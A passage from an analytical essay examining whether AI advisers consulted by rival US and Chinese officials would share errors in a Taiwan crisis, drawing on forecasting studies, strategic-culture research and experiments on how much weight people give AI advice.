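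This is the most direct support for the claim that AI repeats mistakes people already make, but it is weak. Five topics give only five data points, and the p-value is 0.053, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Technology, with 16 early questions, accounts for much of the result. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.55. Spiro is the only author, the models are old, and the fifth topic is listed as science and the environment in the description of the method but as society in the results.

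People and models could also show similar patterns of error by luck. With only 16 early technology questions, a few unexpected delays would make both appear too optimistic.

After ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28. Human forecasters may have noticed the models' biases and corrected for them, or the later questions may have been different. One topic had only six later questions, and the change was not statistically significant.

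Models could also resemble people because they have seen people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that predictions from forecasting sites can get into training data, so a model may repeat the crowd's probability instead of working out its own. This cannot be the whole explanation for Spiro's models. If they had copied the community's final forecasts, they would have been about as accurate as the community, and none was close.

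Even a model that inherited only human mistakes could change the correlation between rivals' errors. Suppose two officials' errors have a shared part with a variance of 0.3 and separate parts with a variance of 0.7 each, so their correlation is 0.3. A model trained on the writing of many such officials might learn the shared mistake while the separate mistakes cancelled out. The errors of two such models would have a correlation close to 1, but their covariance would still be 0.3. In this case the sceptic is right about the danger, even though the correlation rises.

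Spiro's models do not fit this case well, because they shared more error than the community did. He worries instead that a model will confirm a mistake that a colleague might have challenged. His remaining study looked for signs that forecasters had absorbed views from the models. It compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after February 2023, on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release.

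The community tended to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20. But it was also moving towards the eventual outcome, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models' remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it cannot rule out some influence. Metaculus users are also practised forecasters, so they are probably harder to sway than a tired staff officer.

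### Experts and models on the same tasks

Models act only partly like experts in a simulated crisis, which suggests that they don't merely repeat elite opinion. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with models in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The differences varied by model, and the models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players or state their actions directly. The simulated discussions had little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds.

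Those models are now several generations old. The game also had no correct moves, so although the results show that the models did not simply reproduce experts' preferences, they cannot show whether the models shared experts' mistakes. Newer tests mostly do not address this question. In Payne's nuclear games, models played one another, and the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers.

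Forecasting tests compare the accuracy of experts and models, and accuracy limits how much error two advisers can share. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports an average squared error of 0.0225 for a group of ten expert forecasters and 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. By the reasoning used for the Metaculus community, the error these experts shared can hardly have been larger than 0.0225. If two models were as inaccurate as o3 and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the covariance of their errors would be about 0.10. But the experts forecast only some of the questions, and those may have been easier.

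Newer models have done better against people in at least one field. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked models and people to rank business ventures before anyone knew which would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome, and several versions of GPT-5 reached 0.67 to 0.71. The three trained investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Three people are a small sample, and ranking ventures is very different from judging whether a leader will attack. But if models became similarly good at judging rivals, consulting them could reduce the mistakes both sides make, even if the models' remaining errors were highly correlated.

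### Whose mistakes would a Chinese adviser inherit?

The sceptic treats the two elites as one group that makes the same mistakes. Where their beliefs differ, a model that learned mainly from one side could spread that side's mistakes to the other.

When Jack Snyder wrote *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977) for the research institute RAND, American planners were considering limited nuclear strikes, and some assumed that Soviet leaders would respond with similar restraint. Snyder warned that Soviet strategists had grown up with different beliefs and habits concerning nuclear weapons, and might not respond as American theory predicted. His warning is a serious problem for the claim that game theory gave both sides the same outlook.

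Alastair Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) is another standard work on strategic culture, but it partly supports the sceptic. Johnston studied ancient Chinese military texts and the Ming dynasty's policy towards the Mongols. He found that Chinese strategists used the Confucian language of virtue but acted on the belief that enemies are dangerous and that force succeeds when one is strong enough to use it. This belief is close to Western power politics, and strategists on both sides who hold it could overrate threats in the same way.

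Psychological research also finds differences in how people explain ambiguous acts. Abbe reports that American observers tend to point to the actor's character, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes. An American officer might therefore see Chinese landing craft as proof that China is expansionist, while a Chinese officer looking at American carriers might also think of alliance commitments or an approaching election. If so, the American would be more likely to overestimate the chance of an attack. This research describes broad populations, and Abbe notes that some studies found similar biases across cultures.

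*Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), by Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel, draws on Chinese-language writings and interviews with Chinese strategists to compare Chinese and American views of nuclear escalation. Chinese experts doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, but were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear. American experts worried more that a conventional war might become nuclear by accident, but were more confident that nuclear use could stay limited.

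These beliefs could lead to different mistakes on different questions. Beijing might underestimate the risk that fighting over Taiwan leads to nuclear use, while Washington might underestimate how far a limited nuclear strike would spread. These errors would not be strongly correlated, but together they would still be dangerous, because one side could blunder into a situation that the other wrongly believes it can control.

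If both governments' models learned mainly from American writing on nuclear strategy, the two staffs could come to share the American view. This is a reasonable guess because Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people in the values study by Haslett and colleagues, though the study did not ask about war. Chinese officers might then receive a useful warning that a conventional war could become nuclear. They might also come to believe that a nuclear war could be kept small, which many of them do not believe now.

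## How much correlation does AI add once people weigh its advice?

Officials in both governments will probably read their model's answer before deciding whether to adopt it. Even two identical advisers will do little harm if officials in both capitals mostly ignore them, but if officials mostly follow the advice, the governments will repeat the models' errors.

### Mixing human and AI judgement

Suppose that each government's final estimate is a weighted average, where w is the reliance weight:

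government's estimate = w × AI's estimate + (1 − w) × officials' estimate

In the strait, both models estimate a 70 percent chance of an attack. Suppose officials in each capital would have estimated 30 percent on their own. If they give the model's estimate a weight of 0.3, their final estimate is 42 percent. With a weight of 0.7, it is 58 percent. A government that takes precautions above 50 percent would act only at the higher weight.

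The errors combine with the same weights. Give every official and every model an error variance of 1. Let r be the correlation between the two models' errors, h the human baseline, and c the covariance between any official's error and any model's error:

covariance = w² × r + (1 − w)² × h + 2w(1 − w) × c

total variance = w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) × c

The correlation between the two governments' errors is the covariance divided by the total variance. Throughout the table, r is 0.7. All the inputs are illustrative, and the two baselines, 0.3 and 0.6, only roughly span the estimates for human forecasters. "Badly" means by more than one standard deviation of an official's own error.

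| Officials' errors and AI errors | Human baseline | Reliance weight | Total variance | Covariance | Error correlation | Both overestimate badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4.5% |
| Unrelated | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3.9% |
| No AI | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7.3% |
| Unrelated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 3.7% |
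| Unrelated | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 4.2% |
| Related (c = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 3.9% |
| Related (c = 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 5.7% |

If the errors of rival elites have a baseline correlation of 0.6, the sceptic is right that AI adds little. If the baseline is 0.3, AI still adds little when elites give its advice modest weight, but a weight of 0.7 more than doubles the correlation.

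With a baseline of 0.3 and unrelated errors, giving AI advice a weight of 0.3 lowers the covariance between the two governments' errors from 0.30 to 0.21, because the officials' mistakes and the models' mistakes partly cancel out. The covariance in this case is w² − 0.6w + 0.3, where w is the weight on AI advice, and it stays below its starting value at any weight under 0.6. Both governments would judge the crisis better and blunder together less often, even though their errors had become more correlated.

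One sceptical government is enough to reduce the covariance. If Washington gives its model a weight of 0.3 and Beijing gives its own 0.7, the covariance is again 0.21.

These results assume that the models are as accurate as the officials. On the forecasting questions that Spiro used, the models' average squared errors were about twice the human community's. If the models' error variance is 2 instead of 1, a weight of 0.3 on their advice still lowers the covariance slightly, to 0.27, but a weight of 0.7 raises it to 0.71. A variance of 2 may overstate the models' error relative to the officials', since the community's forecast combines many people and a small crisis staff would probably do worse.

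### When officials and models make the same mistake

The weakest assumption is that officials' errors are unrelated to the models' errors. The models learned from much of what officials read. Before ChatGPT's release, Spiro found similar biases in people and models, though only across five topics.

The last two rows of the table therefore set c at 0.3. In the earlier three-part model of error, this means that officials and models on both sides all share one error with a variance of 0.3, and the two models share a further error with a variance of 0.4. Averaging an official's judgment with a model's advice cannot remove the error they all share, so the covariance becomes 0.3 + 0.4w². It rises with any reliance on the models, reaching 0.34 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.50 at a weight of 0.7.

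Even then, light reliance on AI does not make it more likely that both governments badly overestimate the danger. At a weight of 0.3, the chance is 3.9 percent, compared with 4.5 percent without AI, because averaging removes some of each side's separate error. At a weight of 0.7, the chance rises to 5.7 percent.

The sceptic's case is strongest when the baseline is high and the models repeat errors the elites already make. If the baseline and c are both 0.6, the covariance rises only from 0.60 to 0.61 when AI advice has a weight of 0.3, and to 0.65 when it has a weight of 0.7.

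None of these figures includes a constant bias. If both models overstated every danger by 20 points and officials had no bias of their own, a weight of 0.3 would add 6 points to each government's estimates, and a weight of 0.7 would add 14.

### How much weight do people give to advice?

Psychologists have measured something very close to the reliance weight for decades. They ask a person for an estimate, show the person some advice, and ask again:

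weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An officer who starts with an estimate of 30 percent, sees the model's estimate of 70 percent and settles on 42 percent has given the advice a weight of 0.3. For yes-or-no answers, researchers instead count how often people switch to the adviser's answer, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction".

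*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. People gave advice an average weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5, so people usually trust themselves a little too much. Age, gender and how individualistic a country's culture is made no difference. The result for culture is weak evidence that Americans and Chinese people would not differ much, although the participants were mostly ordinary people estimating things like distances.

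In recent experiments, the weight people gave to AI advice covered almost the whole possible range. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after seeing either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks with advice from two AI sources, and kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement. A staff that consulted two models with similar errors might therefore give them a combined weight of about two-thirds while believing it had checked one against the other.

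At the other extreme, participants in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but gave about as much to charity as people who received no advice. Spiro's data on the Metaculus community suggest a weight of about 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.03 to 0.07, though many of those forecasters may never have asked a model.

The evidence therefore doesn't support a single weight. A weight of 0.3 to 0.5 seems a reasonable starting guess for officials who think their model is good, and 0.7 is possible if they see several models agree.

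### Can officers tell when the advice is wrong?

A fixed weight applies equally to good and bad advice, so officials who gave the model less weight whenever it was wrong would do much better than the table suggests.

People can tell correct AI advice from wrong advice to some extent, but not well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 percent of the time. When its advice was presented more richly, people followed correct advice more often (77 percent of cases instead of 68) but overrode wrong advice less often (35 percent instead of 44). The richer presentation made people trust the advice more without making them better at judging it.

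Experts make somewhat fewer errors when AI advice is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. Some of them would have been wrong without any advice, but both groups did worse with the AI's wrong suggestions than people who saw no suggestions.

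In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. People did so in 23 percent of cases.

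People who knew a little about AI trusted its advice more than those who knew the least or the most. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. For trials where the AI was wrong, a statistical model that adjusted for background predicted rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.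 The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group barely responded to this information.

This supports the sceptic, because it suggests that training can keep officers from following a machine blindly. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That would make distrust the bigger problem, but the true rate of distrust is probably much lower, because they counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. Someone who was already right, and whom the AI agreed with, therefore appears to count as having rejected the advice.

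The cadets' answers were also easier to check than an answer about the bluff. They had a guide to wing and tail shapes and could see enough of the aircraft to confirm an answer, while an officer in the strait has no such guide to a leader's intentions. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues also point out that even a well-trained officer would follow bad advice if standing orders required it.

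Evidence on senior officers is more limited. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about when they would trust AI in strategic decisions, but officers may not treat a model's answer the way they say they would. The test closest to a nuclear crisis may be an undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, which put participants in the position of a Soviet officer who had to judge a missile warning in 1983 and found signs that they relied too much on AI. No comparable experiment seems to exist for Chinese officers.

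### Following the AI at the same moments

An average weight of 0.3 can also come from people who treat advice very differently. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* notes that some people may ignore advice, some may adopt it and some may settle halfway between it and their own judgment.

Suppose officials on each side adopt their model's answer outright on 30 percent of questions and ignore it on the rest. Suppose also that the officials' own errors have a baseline correlation of 0.3 between the two sides and are unrelated to the models' errors. If the two sides choose those questions independently, the covariance is still 0.21. But neither side reduces its errors by averaging its judgment with the model's, so the chance that both badly overestimate the danger is 4.0 percent instead of 2.3. If both sides follow their models on the same 30 percent of questions,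 the covariance doubles to 0.42 and the chance rises to 5.7 percent, above the 4.5 percent without AI.

A fast crisis could produce this pattern because both staffs would be short of time at once. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that speed pushes leaders towards intuitive judgements, although faster warning from AI could also give them more time to think. The harder rounds in the aircraft test had a similar but small effect, though they combined time pressure with poorer images.

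Stress doesn't always make people trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the plane down. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that people stick to their first view, particularly when they are confident, and treat advice differently depending on whether it confirms that view. Officials who already fear an attack may therefore take a mistaken model seriously precisely when its advice confirms their fear.

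### When the forces overlap

The combined effect of the forces that separate advisers depends on whether they correct the same mistakes. Suppose Washington and Beijing each fine-tune a model on records of past exercises and then let it retrieve records. Either step alone would halve the shared error in each adviser. If the two steps correct different mistakes, a quarter of that error remains in each adviser, and the covariance falls to a sixteenth of its original value. If retrieval only supplies records the model already learned from, half of the error remains, and the covariance falls only to a quarter of its original value.

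Several forces may also weaken together. In the first hours of a crisis, intelligence about intentions is scarce, staffs use standard prompts they prepared beforehand, and officials have little time to question the models' answers. The models keep their fine-tuning and political training, but these may not cover the new situation. In a hypothetical slow crisis, good intelligence and careful prompts might reduce the correlation between the models' errors to 0.4, and officials might give their models a weight of 0.3. If the baseline and c are both 0.3, the covariance is then 0.31. If a fast crisis raises both the models' correlation and their weight to 0.7, the covariance rises to 0.50.

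### Would opposed errors be safer?

Governments are not necessarily safer when their AI advisers make different mistakes. *AI Arms and Influence* warns that differences between models could produce unexpected dynamics, depending on which systems states deploy. These differences may be most dangerous if each government's adviser favours that government, as Qwen did when it took China's side in disputes.

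Suppose each side really has a 50 percent chance of winning a war over Taiwan, and each would suffer losses worth 10 percent of what they are fighting over. Each government should accept any settlement that gives it at least 40 percent, and many settlements would satisfy both. Now suppose each adviser puts its own side's chance at 65 percent and its government believes it. Each government then demands at least 55 percent, and no settlement can satisfy both because the demands add up to 110 percent.

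The two errors about America's chance of winning are +15 and −15 points. Opposed errors like these would lower the correlation, but they make both governments overconfident. Research cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links overconfidence to war and miscalculation.

A shared error would do less damage here than on the question about the bluff, where it leads both sides to prepare for an attack that neither has planned. If both advisers wrongly gave the United States a 65 percent chance, Washington would demand at least 55 percent and Beijing at least 25, so they could still settle, though on terms too favorable to Washington.

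Whether a settlement is possible in this example also depends on the reliance weight. If officials have no bias and give their advisers a weight of 0.3, each government demands at least 44.5 percent, so a settlement is still possible. At a weight of 0.7, each demands at least 50.5 percent, so no settlement is possible.

Shared caution could make a settlement possible again. If both advisers also doubled the estimated cost of war to 20 percent, each government would demand only 45 percent, even after fully accepting its adviser's favouritism. But the caution would have to affect both sides. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, models often recommended less escalation to China than to the United States. If the advisers did the same, Beijing's might urge restraint while Washington's urged it to press its advantage, and Washington could push far enough that Beijing would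 fight.
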